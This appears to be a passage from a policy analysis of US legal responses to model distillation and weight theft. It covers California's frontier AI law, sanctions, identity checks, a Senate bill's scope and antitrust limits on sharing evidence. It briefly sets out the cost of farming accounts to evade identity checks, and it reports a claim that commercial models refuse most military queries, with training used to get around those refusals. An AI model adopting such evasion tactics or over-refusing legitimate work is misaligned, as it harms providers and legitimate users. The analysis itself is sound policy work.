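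California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a plan that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or staff. The state sets no minimum level of security, so a company that promised only SL2 would comply by delivering it. Developers must report a theft of weights as a safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so they would not have to file such a report if a spy agency copied a model and used it for research.

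### Would penalties slow the copying?

Supporters of sanctions argue that copying is almost free of risk. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*) that China may be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind and copy for 5–10% of what American companies spend. There is no public proof of such a plan, but if Harrigan is right about the savings, closing a few accounts won't deter copying.

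Sanctions that freeze a company's assets might deter copying. They would hurt a company like Alibaba, which has foreign shareholders and sells cloud services abroad, far more than a lab with little business outside China. They would also come too late for abilities that have already spread. When a lab publishes its weights, it passes on what it copied, and other developers can build on those weights without querying Claude. Just Security acknowledges that controls on named companies can't easily restrict this second round of copying. Sanctions are therefore more likely to discourage the largest campaigns than to stop distillation.

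Stricter identity checks would work sooner, but honest customers would bear much of the burden. Suppose a provider has a million honest customers and 25,000 fake accounts. If a passport check removes 90% of the fake accounts and drives away 2% of honest customers, the provider loses 20,000 customers to remove 22,500 fake accounts. Copiers could then pay real people to open accounts. At $50 each, 25,000 accounts would cost $1.25 million, adding about 14% to the $9 million assumed earlier for Alibaba's answers. The checks would also create a store of passport scans that could attract thieves, and would hinder outside researchers who want to test anonymously what ordinary customers get.

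### Who else the rules could catch

The Senate bill exempts training that the model's owner has authorized and covers only closed models, so developers could go on distilling their own models and open ones. But the bill sets no minimum scale, despite the words "large-scale" in its title, and its definition of a "person of concern" includes any foreigner who extracts a model's abilities without permission. A student in Berlin who trained a small model on a few thousand of ChatGPT's answers, against OpenAI's terms, would fit the definition. Officials would be unlikely to pursue such a case, but if they formally identified the student, the president would have to impose sanctions or sign a waiver.

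The bill would also let companies decide much of what counts as an attack through their terms of service. A developer could forbid outsiders from training copies of its model for safety tests, and a foreign researcher who did so anyway would risk penalties under the bill as well as a closed account. Congress could fix this by setting a minimum number of exchanges with the model before copying counts as an attack, and by exempting research that doesn't produce a competing product.

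The government has its own reasons to want a clear legal definition of illegal copying. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the House bill but argues that Congress should distinguish copying by fraud from the distillation that the government itself does with models it has lawfully bought. It reports that commercial models refuse up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries, which gives the armed forces a reason to use training to get around those refusals. Under the AI Cyber Defense Act, NIST would have to make a similar distinction between attacks and the ordinary sharing of open models.

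Sanctions could also disrupt American companies that build on Chinese open models. If Alibaba's property were frozen, a company whose product runs on Qwen would need to know whether it could keep using the weights, pay for support or install an update. Just Security, which favours action, says the government would need to issue licences and allow transition periods to limit the disruption.

### Sharing evidence with rivals

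The September advisory asks providers to compare records, but US competition law limits what they may agree on as competitors. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that companies were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. In its view, narrow exchanges of technical warning signs would probably survive a court challenge, but each would need its own legal analysis, and cautious company lawyers would slow the sharing.

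In 2014 the US competition authorities announced that sharing information about cyberattacks should not raise antitrust problems, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a narrower protection for AI. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) would let a company accused of breaking competition law defend itself by showing that it had cooperated in good faith, solely to address a listed security risk such as distillation. The senators have also filed the proposal as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. Senate, *SA 6561*). An affirmative defence doesn't prevent a lawsuit, so the company would still have to prove in court that it qualified.

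Shared blacklists pose a greater risk to customers than shared warning signs. A start-up wrongly banned by one provider can switch to another, but if all three act on the same mistaken report, it may lose access to every leading American model at once. The providers can reduce this risk by sharing network addresses, payment patterns and methods of attack, and letting each company investigate its own accounts. They don't need to exchange prices or customer lists, and doing so could turn security cooperation into the collusion that competition law is meant to prevent.
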